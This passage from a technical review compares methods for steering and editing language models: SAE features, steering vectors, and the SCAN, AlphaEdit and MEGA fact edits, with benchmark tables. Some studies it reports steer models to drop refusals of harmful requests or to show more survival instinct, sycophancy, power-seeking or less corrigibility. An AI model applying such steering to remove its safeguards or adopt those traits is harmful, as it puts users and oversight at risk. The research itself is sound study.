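| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection on examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Both results fit the distinction between detecting a concept and producing it.

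Wu and colleagues steered by adding the feature's decoder direction to the hidden state, just as they added the mean-difference vector. In both cases the strength of the addition did not depend on the input, so the comparison tested only the directions. It is not evidence that scaling a feature where it is already active works badly. Wu and colleagues also accept that the labels partly explain the features' poor results, since automatic labelling tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

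Arad and colleagues reran the test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with high output scores. The table compares their steering scores with the results of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
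| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from feature selection, but their rerun scored higher than the original even without the filter. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain came before any filtering, perhaps because they applied the edit differently. The filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31. It discards every concept whose feature fails the test, while the other methods had to attempt all 500. The filtered score shows that good features exist for some concepts, but it is a poor guide to how well an SAE would do on a concept that a user picks in advance.

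Later comparisons cast doubt on the value of the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a language model to select features based on evidence about both their inputs and their outputs, and measured average steering scores as the filter kept more or fewer of the 500 concepts. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this selection scored 30.5 percent higher than the output-score filter and 23.2 percent higher than no filter, so the output-score filter was about 6 percent worse than no filter. Even the better selection scored far below prompting. Raising the unfiltered score of 0.140 by 23 percent gives about 0.17, compared with 0.731 for prompting at the same layer in the original results.

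Jørgensen and Hansen got much closer to the supervised methods on Gemma-2-9B. They matched features to Stack Exchange tags, discarded features with an output score below 0.001, kept the 50 best remaining pairs from each forum and tuned the strength of each edit separately. Steering came close to the reference score for LoRA but fell short of prompting. Again, they chose concepts for which they had found a good feature. They also found that SAEs with many active features per token could steer well, so high sparsity may not be essential. This is less surprising because clamping a mostly inactive feature acts much like adding a steering vector.

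The dispute has therefore narrowed. Some carefully selected SAE features steer a model about as well as fine-tuning does, but none of these studies shows that an SAE can do this for most concepts. Prompting still performs much better on this benchmark.

Prompting does not win every comparison, however. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tried to stop models from producing harmful text, including under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), combines many features. For pairs of safe and unsafe answers, they compute how much more strongly each feature is active on the safe ones, Δa_j, and how much more often. They keep features that rank in the top 35 percent on both measures and build the vector

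$$v = \sum_{j\ \text{kept}} \Delta a_j\, f_j + b_2$$

Apart from the constant b₂, this is roughly the mean difference between safe and unsafe hidden states with the less relevant features filtered out. Wang and colleagues scaled it to the length of the ordinary mean-difference vector to make the comparison fair. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, averaged over two datasets, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

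| Model | Measure | No edit | Best prompt for safety | Mean difference | STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | Safe responses | 60.0 | 63.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| | Mathematics | 67.6 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Safe responses | 83.9 | 88.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| | Mathematics | 75.7 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe responses | 59.1 | 61.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
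| | Mathematics | 44.0 | 41.6 | 44.4 | 39.4 |

Both kinds of steering beat prompting, probably because a jailbreak can counteract an instruction in the prompt more easily than a vector in the hidden state. STA was the safest method on all three models, beating the mean difference by 1.5 to 3.6 points. But it lost 2.5 to 4.6 points in mathematics, while the mean difference lost at most 0.5. Filtering the vector through sparse features made it stronger but, judging by the mathematics scores, less local.

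### Long series of fact edits

SCAN uses sparse features to make many fact edits in succession. It relies on a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input using few active features. The method first traces which features contributed to the old answer. Let A be a matrix whose entries estimate the direct effect of each feature on each later one. Two-step effects are then A², three-step effects A³, and the total is

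$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

SCAN selects the features with the largest total effects, then uses only those active on the last token of the subject. This restriction matters because features active on other tokens can be too general. For example, prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart (Dutch for both) activated the same two features outside the names. Both features promote the names of languages in general, so editing them for one man could also change the model's answer for the other.

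Gradient descent then changes the decoder directions of the chosen features from f_u to f̂_u, so that the new answer becomes likely. For a new prompt, SCAN traces the features again and computes J, the number of features shared with the stored edit divided by the number found in either. The edit applies only if J passes a threshold τ:

$$\Delta h(x) = \begin{cases} \sum_u c_u(x)\,(\hat f_u - f_u) & \text{if } J(x) \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

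In Qwen3-8B, J averaged 0.59 for rewordings of an edited fact and 0.16 for questions about other subjects. A threshold of 0.25 correctly classified 99 percent of the rewordings and 93 percent of the questions about other subjects.

*SCAN* reports results after 1,000 successive CounterFact edits. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers to the original question, a reworded question, and questions the edit should not affect.

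| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 5.0 / 2.8 / 4.4 | 9.3 / 5.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 55.4 / 18.4 / 32.6 | 91.9 / 25.9 / 74.5 | 97.7 / 39.6 / 45.9 |
| GRACE | 100 / 0.4 / 99.8 | 100 / 0.7 / 100 | 100 / 1.0 / 99.8 |
| SCAN | 100 / 89.3 / 92.0 | 100 / 98.3 / 93.0 | 100 / 86.7 / 95.1 |

MEMIT stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J when it inserted them all at once, but in this comparison it made edits in batches of 100, each on top of the last. SCAN preserved performance on six general benchmarks through 3,000 edits, while MEMIT's accuracy fell towards zero after 2,000.

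These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of sparse features. SCAN leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores its edits in copies of the transcoder's decoder directions. The threshold switches these copies off on most text, so edits cannot accumulate there, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit change weights that the model uses for every input. GRACE also stores edits separately and preserves other answers just as well, but it almost never applies an edit when the prompt is reworded. SCAN's clearest contribution is therefore a better test of whether two prompts concern the same fact. The test adds computation, because SCAN must trace features for each new prompt to determine whether an edit applies.

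### Permanent concept edits

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, uses an SAE to change a model's weights permanently, so that nothing extra has to run afterwards. The models are image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and not language models. Flovik trains an SAE on the activations x that enter the final layer and finds the feature most associated with a class, such as churches. If f_j is entry j of that feature's decoder direction, the edit changes each final-layer weight from w_ij to

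$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\, \max(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha\, |f_j|)$$

with a plus sign to strengthen the feature and a minus sign to suppress it. With α = 1.5, suppression multiplies the weights by 0.1 where |f_j| is 0.6 and by 0.85 where it is 0.1. The factor does not depend on the class i, so the edit has the same effect as scaling the activations x_j themselves. It is a form of neuron scaling in which the SAE supplies the multipliers, and it also weakens anything else that those activations carry.

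On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. This held across ten SAEs trained from different starting points, even though their features varied. Some side effects had no obvious explanation. For example, a feature for towers was active on both churches and old column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. Side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes that share more features.

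Flovik also adapted ROME to these classifiers and tried steering with the same SAE feature. Both methods suppressed a class about as completely as the permanent edit, with similarly small side effects. The choice of method made little difference to precision in this simple setting, the last layer of a classifier with few classes.

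## Adding a steering vector

Computing a steering vector requires only texts with and without the concept, not a dictionary of features. The same vector is added for every input, so whether steering works depends on the vector's direction and on how it affects later layers.

### The difference of means

For N pairs of examples, with hidden states h⁺ (with the concept) and h⁻ (without it), the vector is

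$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \right)$$

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) paired two copies of the same multiple-choice question, one answered "A" and the other "B". One of the answers shows the target behaviour. They recorded the hidden state at the answer's token. Because the question is the same, much of the unrelated content cancels when the two states are subtracted. They randomised which letter showed the behaviour, since otherwise v would partly encode the difference between "A" and "B".

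Any other consistent difference between the two sets also enters the vector. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the first for anger and the second for sentence length. Two angry examples lie at (3, 2) and (5, 4), and two calm ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The means are (4, 3) and (0, 0), so their difference is v = (4, 3). Adding v raises anger by 4 but also raises sentence length by 3. This unwanted part makes up 9/25, or 36 percent, of the vector's squared length. If the calm sentences were as long as the angry ones on average, their mean would be (0, 3) and v would be (4, 0).

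Averaging more examples of the same kind would not fix this, because it removes random differences but keeps consistent ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from different samples of 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But when they kept the questions and changed the format of the training prompts, for example by adding instructions, the similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. If two vectors of equal length share one component and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is the fraction of their squared length that lies in the shared component, which is only 7 percent for a similarity of 0.07. Even so, the vectors from different formats steered about equally well on average.

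### Layer, token position and coefficient

Tan and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer on a separate set of questions. The best layer was nearly the same for many behaviours: layer 13 in Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They suggest that each layer represents text at a different level of abstraction, and that steering works best where that level matches the concept.

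Token position matters both when computing the vector and when adding it. Tan and colleagues computed it from the answer token and added it at the last token, which suits a test that depends on a single letter. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) studied 36 writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* and averaged the hidden states over every token of a response. Averaging makes sense for a style such as a formal tone, because no single token contains it.

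The coefficient has to be large enough to have a clear effect but small enough to keep the text coherent. Subbiah and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 at two layers, then refined the best value in steps of 0.1. They kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly among those where a language model rated the text's coherence at 75 out of 100 or more on average. They tested each setting on only five questions, so luck probably influenced some of the choices.

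A coefficient that works in one model may do nothing in another, because later layers normalise the hidden state, so the vector's effect depends on its relative size. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a fixed coefficient had no effect in two of seven runs. All seven responded once the coefficient was a multiple of the average length of each model's hidden states, but the responses were small and erratic. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding one unit of the vector raised the rate of incorrect answers from 53 to 80 percent. Subtracting one unit also raised it, to 78 percent, whereas subtracting a vector that controlled incorrectness should have lowered it.

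### Training the vector

Gradient descent can instead search for a vector that has the desired effect on the output, while keeping the model's weights fixed. For a given prompt, let L_p be the negative log-probability of an answer that shows the concept, and L_n that of an answer that shows the opposite. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the vector minimises L_p. This rewards any change that makes the example answers more likely, including a shift towards a length or format they share. Preference objectives, such as RePS, use both answers and reward the vector for making the first more likely relative to the second. The gap L_n − L_p equals the log-odds of the first answer over the second.

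Xu and colleagues propose an objective called SPLIT, which also tries to keep the text usable:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_p L_p + \lambda_n L_n + \gamma \max\bigl(0,\ \theta - (L_n - L_p)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are meant to keep both answers probable, on the theory that a model that has become incoherent would give both a low probability. The last term adds a penalty until the log-odds reach a margin θ. If, for example, λ_p and λ_n are 1 and γ is 3, the loss below the margin is 4L_p − 2L_n + 3θ, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Above the margin, only L_p + L_n remains, so training makes both answers more likely, and widening the gap between them does not itself lower the loss.

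Xu and colleagues compared the resulting vectors on three tests. Psychopathy is a classification test of that personality trait, scored as a percentage. PowerSeeking scores open-ended answers from 0 to 4, and AxBench scores run from 0 to 2.

| Model | Vector | Psychopathy | PowerSeeking | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 50 | 1.87 | 0.50 |
| | Difference of means | 53 | 2.95 | 1.06 |
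| | SFT | 97 | 3.30 | 1.45 |
| | RePS | 98 | 3.61 | 1.56 |
| | SPLIT | 99 | 3.62 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 50 | 2.24 | 0.47 |
| | Difference of means | 55 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| | SFT | 97 | 3.58 | 1.58 |
| | RePS | 88 | 3.63 | 1.64 |
| | SPLIT | 98 | 3.65 | 1.65 |

On Psychopathy, the difference-of-means vector gained only three questions out of 100 over the unedited Gemma model, while training gained 47 to 49, possibly because a direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it, as with sparse features. This result is not typical of the difference-of-means vector, which did much better on the open-ended tests and closed about half the gap between the unedited model and SPLIT on AxBench.

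The choice of objective mattered less than whether the vector was trained. On Gemma, SPLIT beat RePS by one Psychopathy question and by 0.09 points on AxBench, where the test set had only 80 prompts. A high Psychopathy score is a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. A Gemma vector trained with DPO, another preference objective, scored 99 percent on Psychopathy but only 0.63 on AxBench, barely above the unedited model. Trained vectors can match weight edits on these tests. With SPLIT, a vector scored 1.65 on AxBench and a LoRA adapter scored 1.64.

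### Filtering out unrelated content

Instead of training the vector, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, try to clean the examples. They encode every example with an SAE and calculate Δa_j, the difference in feature j's average activation between the two sets. They keep the k features with the largest differences in either direction, set the rest to zero, decode, and add back each example's reconstruction error ε. The difference of means is then

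$$v_k = \sum_{j\ \text{in top } k} \Delta a_j\, f_j + \left(\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}\right)$$

This is the ordinary vector without the features that differ least. Leaving those out removes many small differences, but it can't remove a large one. In the example with angry sentences, length differs by 3 and anger by 4, so a feature for sentence length would almost certainly remain. Any unrelated difference that the SAE fails to capture also remains.

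The results on Llama-3.1-8B are mixed. Zhao and colleagues steered 50 answers per concept and measured how much the percentage showing the target behaviour increased.

| Concept | Ordinary vector | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
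| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |

With the best value of k for each concept, the filtered vector beats the ordinary one on five of six concepts, but the best k varies, and choosing it on the test questions makes the method look better than it is. At a fixed k of 1,000, the average rises from 19.7 to 23.3 points, a gain of about two answers in 50. At k = 5,000 it falls slightly. Zhao and colleagues also applied the filter to vectors from linear classifiers, but the average fell at every k, from 17.3 points to between 12.3 and 16.3.

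They also tested their explanation by adding the discarded features back in increasing amounts, which usually made steering worse. This shows that enough unrelated content harms steering, though the largest amounts were well above what the ordinary vector contains.

### Writing a fact into a hidden state

A vector can also insert a fact if it goes in at the right token. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, presented an early method, REMEDI, which turns a written attribute such as "plays the oboe" into a vector for a person or thing. It averages the model's hidden states over the words of the attribute to get h_attr, then adds

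$$\Delta h = W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

to the hidden state at the last token of the name, at one layer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every fact. Hernandez and colleagues trained them on thousands of examples with three goals: make a fitting continuation likely (John the oboist goes to work at "the concert hall"), make the old answer unlikely, and leave predictions for the words in between unchanged. A new fact then needs no further training.

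In one experiment, GPT-J read a sentence from a person's biography and ranked 28 occupations. It ranked the correct one first 55 percent of the time, and adding REMEDI's vector raised this to 71 percent. Without the biography in the prompt, accuracy was 5 percent, and the vector alone raised it to 66 percent. So the vector could largely replace the text, and it also helped when the model had the text but didn't use it.

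On CounterFact, REMEDI made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.2 percent of cases, compared with 80.2 percent when the prompt simply stated the new fact and 100 percent for ROME. REMEDI never changed answers about similar subjects, while ROME scored 79.1 percent on that test. But REMEDI's perfect locality follows from its design, because it acts only on a name the user has selected. The vector also changed more than the stated fact. Adding a vector for the claim that Leonhard Euler worked in opera led GPT-J to write that he was born in Venice.

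Later methods include an automatic test for when to apply the edit. *SAKE* represents a fact by many prompts, including rewordings of the fact and its consequences. A language model can generate these prompts. *SAKE* records the last layer's hidden state for each prompt twice, first with the prompt alone and then with added text that leads the model to the new answer. It then fits a map m(h) = Ah + b that gives the first set of states the mean and covariance of the second. If the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the edit reduces to adding the difference of means. The map is applied to a new prompt only if its representation lies within a set distance of the centre of the first set.

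Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, extended this approach with a method, MEGA. They first examined models after successful edits by ROME and other methods, and found that attention in the middle and late layers promoted the new answer most. MEGA therefore applies such maps across those layers. The table gives the results, in percent, for 120 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, made one at a time. The last column covers two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact.

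| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Unrelated facts unchanged | New fact holds under doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 81 | 91 | 3 / 41 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 83 | 94 | 12 / 54 |
| SAKE | 98 | 83 | 84 | 92 / 96 |
| MEGA | 99 | 91 | 89 | 100 / 97 |

The activation methods have a clear advantage only when the prompt expresses doubt. ROME writes the fact at the subject's name, so later words can still lead the model back to the old answer. SAKE changes the hidden state just before the model answers, when no layers remain to reverse the change. Locality is slightly worse, because the distance test sometimes accepts an unrelated prompt. On a second benchmark, which tests edits to facts about well-known people and places, MEGA's success on the edited fact itself fell to 82 percent, compared with 99 percent for ROME.

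### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how steering varies between inputs. For each question, they added the vector at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-odds of the answer that shows the behaviour, and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question. Across 40 datasets, slopes varied widely, and in several datasets nearly half of the questions had a negative slope.

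Braun and colleagues found a similar problem with Llama-2-7b-Chat on 36 datasets. The average effect was positive for every training prompt format, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of questions. That proportion ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

A steering vector can increase a behaviour on average while reducing it on some questions, if its effect also depends on something other than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that many vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was one particular letter, or "Yes" rather than "No". Suppose a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the behaviour but also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "B" over "A". The total shift is 2.5 when "B" shows the behaviour and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when "A" does. If each letter shows the behaviour equally often, the average shift is 1, even though the vector moves half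 the questions the wrong way. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters in their training examples, so balancing them doesn't solve the problem. These biases explained much of the variation in the vectors' effects in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

Disagreement between the training pairs is another cause. Let d_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻ be the difference for one pair. Since v is the average of these differences,

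$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v \cdot d_i = v \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert^2$$

Because v is the average of the differences between the pairs, its average match with them is positive whenever v isn't zero, even if the pairs disagree widely. If six differences are +3 along some direction and four are −2, then v is +1 and points the wrong way for four of the ten pairs. Braun and colleagues found that the differences mostly agreed with v for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, while many were nearly at right angles to it for the hardest. Steering also worked better where the two sets of hidden states overlapped less along v. A user can check both the agreement and the overlap before steering.

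In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. But the evidence is a correlation, and poorly written questions would also make the activation differences inconsistent. Tan and colleagues list low-quality data and labels that combine several behaviours as possible causes. The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were largely the same as in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the cause is probably in the datasets or in something the two models share.

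A wrong-way shift does not always change the answer. If the log-odds of the desired answer fall from 5 to 4, that answer is still the more likely one. The proportion of wrong-way inputs also counts tiny shifts the same as large ones, so it indicates how unpredictable steering is but not how many answers got worse.

These studies used multiple-choice questions, but Subbiah and colleagues tested free text from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Success varied just as much, this time between styles. Bullet points, formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The constant gate may explain this, since formality applies to every word but rhyme matters only at the end of a line.

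Many vectors also had a weaker effect on style when Subbiah and colleagues tested them on writing emails and summaries instead of the short questions used to build them. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since a different language model judged the new tasks on a different scale. Tan and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem when they added instructions to the prompt. Their vectors transferred less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings. This is a drawback because people often use steering to produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

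## Which inputs an edit affects: locality

An edit can fail to be local in three ways. It can affect unrelated inputs, as when changing the location the model gives for the Eiffel Tower also changes the one it gives for the Louvre. It can change other facts about the edited subject, such as who designed the Tower. It can make the model worse at its task on the inputs it targets, for example by making a letter of complaint so angry that it stops making sense.

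### Gate leakage and direction overlap

Overlapping directions cause interference, and the gate scales it. If another concept k has the direction w_k, an edit Δh(x) = g(x) d changes its measurement, w_k · h, by

$$w_k \cdot \Delta h(x) = g(x)\,(w_k \cdot d)$$

The change is zero if either g(x) or w_k · d is zero. Gate leakage means that g(x) is nonzero on an input the edit should leave alone. Direction overlap means that w_k · d is nonzero for a concept that should stay the same. If w_k · d is 2, the measurement shifts by 2 on a target input with a gate of 1, and by 0.2 on an unrelated input with a gate of 0.1.

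A perfect gate would prevent every side effect on unrelated inputs, whatever the direction. But the gate has to be open on target inputs, so only the choice of direction can protect other concepts there. With ROME, these include the subject's other facts, such as who designed the Tower. (RAVEL tests this kind of separation for sparse features.)

The gates of the different methods lead to different predictions about leakage:

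| Edit | Unrelated inputs it should affect most |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | All inputs equally |
| Clamping a feature upwards | Inputs where the feature is absent |
| Scaling a neuron or feature | Other texts that activate the same unit |
| Rank-one edit | Inputs whose keys resemble the edited key |

These predictions apply to one token at one layer. Attention in later layers can copy the added vector to tokens where the gate was closed, which matters for fact edits.

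### Tests on neighbouring facts

CounterFact tests for leakage between facts with neighbourhood prompts, which are questions about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues chose subjects for which the original answer is true. If an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, a neighbourhood prompt might be about Montesquieu's native language. The model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". These subjects probably have keys similar to the edited subject's, so a rank-one edit should leak most to them.

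*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the test harder by stating the edited fact first. The prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table gives the percentage of prompts that GPT-J passed after single edits.

| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Edited fact stated first |
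|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also does worse on the harder test, probably because seeing "English" in a sentence makes the model more likely to produce that word again. An edit's effect is therefore its gap from the unedited model. On the harder test, this gap grows from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 point to 23 for MEMIT. Fine-tuning has a gap of only 9 points there, but it also carried over poorly to rewordings in the original benchmark, so part of its locality comes from making a weaker edit.

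The gate opens at "Danielle Darrieux", as it should, but attention can then carry the added vector to the question about Montesquieu. These failures are therefore probably not mainly caused by the gate opening on the wrong inputs. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the result a "loud fact". After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre led the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

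Mentioning the Louvre also raised the score of "Vatican", which is a case of direction overlap. The pass rate misses such changes because it compares only two words. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the KL divergence between the predictions of the unedited model, P, and the edited model, P\*:

$$\sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

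In GPT-J, stating the edited fact first made this divergence about 5 times larger for ROME and 11 times larger for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times larger for fine-tuning.

### AlphaEdit: closing the gate on chosen facts

A rank-one edit leaks onto another subject when the two keys overlap. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this overlap for a chosen set of keys. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of the facts to preserve, which they estimate from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. A weight change ΔW leaves the layer's output for all of them unchanged if

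$$\Delta W K_0 = 0, \qquad \text{because then} \qquad (W + \Delta W)K_0 = W K_0$$

To satisfy this condition, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvalue of an eigenvector u is the sum of (u · k)² over all preserved keys k, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has any component along u. Fang and colleagues collect the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Û and form the projection

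$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}, \qquad P K_0 = 0$$

Multiplying a key by P removes every part of it that the preserved keys use. Any weight change of the form ΔP therefore gives zero on K₀, and the method can search among such changes for one that stores the new facts. With new keys K₁, wanted values V₁ and the keys K_p of earlier edits, it minimises

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2$$

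The first term stores the new facts, the next protects earlier edits, and the last keeps the change small. Writing R for V₁ − WK₁ and S for K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ, the solution is

$$\Delta W = R K_1^{\top} P\,(S P + I)^{-1}$$

MEMIT includes K₀K₀ᵀ inside the inverse, so its update trades off damage to old facts against success on new ones, whereas AlphaEdit rules out that damage before optimising.

For a single new fact with key k\*, the formula reduces to a rank-one edit with the gate

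$$g(x) = \frac{(P k_*) \cdot k(x)}{1 + k_* \cdot P k_*}$$

The gate is zero for every preserved key. In the earlier two-neuron example, the Eiffel Tower's key was (3, 1), another text's key was (3, 0), and ROME's gate on the other text was 0.09. If the preserved keys use only the first neuron, P keeps only the second, and the gate on the other text is exactly zero. But the gate on the Tower is now 1/2, because P has removed most of its key. Protecting more facts makes P remove more of each new key.

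In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01. Preserved facts can therefore shift slightly, and the proof doesn't cover facts outside the sample. The projection also doesn't stop attention from carrying the new value from the edited subject to a later question.

The table gives CounterFact results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Each cell shows three percentages: how often the new answer was more probable than the old one on the original wording, how often it was on a rewording, and how often the correct answer remained more probable than the new one for similar subjects.

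| Model | No edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |
| GPT-J | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 |

AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on every measure, but Llama-3-8B's score on similar subjects still fell by 22 points. Guessing would score 50, so the model lost more than half of its original margin over guessing. Its general ability held up better, and it kept its scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits. With the other methods, those scores approached zero after 2,000 edits.

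Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these CounterFact scores and then tested the method on other models. In Qwen2.5-3B, AlphaEdit put the new answer ahead 99.8 percent of the time and lowered the score on similar subjects from 84.0 to 80.0 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, it put the new answer ahead 45.3 percent of the time, and the score on similar subjects fell from 86.1 to 55.2 percent. They suspect that the normalisation after Gemma's feed-forward part distorts the edit. This could explain why the new answer often fails to come out ahead, but not why the score on similar subjects falls, because a change that is zero before normalisation is still zero after it. The method also failed on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence against it because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance.

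Suresh and Hariharan also continued up to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested scored close to 50 percent on all three CounterFact measures. By 10,000, GPT-J had recovered to 97.8 percent on new answers, and the researchers could not rule out an error in the evaluation. The evidence of damage to Llama-3-8B is more convincing because it also appeared on other tests, including a reading comprehension benchmark where the model's score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

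### Side effects of steering

A steering vector applies to every input, so any overlap between its direction and another behaviour should show up whenever the model is tested on that behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SteeringSafety*, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, and then tested them on 18 datasets covering nine areas.

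Three of their five methods add a vector. The most consistently effective one, which they call DIM, instead removes a direction r of length one from the hidden state:

$$\Delta h = -(r \cdot h)\, r$$

Directional ablation has the gate −(r · h), so it most changes the inputs on which the direction r is strongest. A variant called ACE shifts the component along r towards its average on the negative examples, so it acts much like a clamp.

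To summarise side effects, Siu and colleagues take the change y′ − y on each of the N datasets outside the target area and compute

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y'_i - y_i)^2}$$

Changes of +2, −2 and +10 points give an entanglement of 6. Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also makes an improvement count as a side effect.

All five methods had substantial side effects. Social behaviours, such as not agreeing uncritically with the user, worsened by up to 76 percent. Removing refusal often made moral judgements worse, by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination moved some models' political views to the right, by up to 25 percent, and others' to the left, by up to 28 percent. These are the largest shifts across many combinations of model and method, so typical ones are smaller. A real connection between accuracy and politics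 should push every model the same way, so a more likely cause of the political shifts is accidental overlap between directions, which differs from model to model.

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a small amount on average. A setting can evidently pass such a filter and still change other behaviours.

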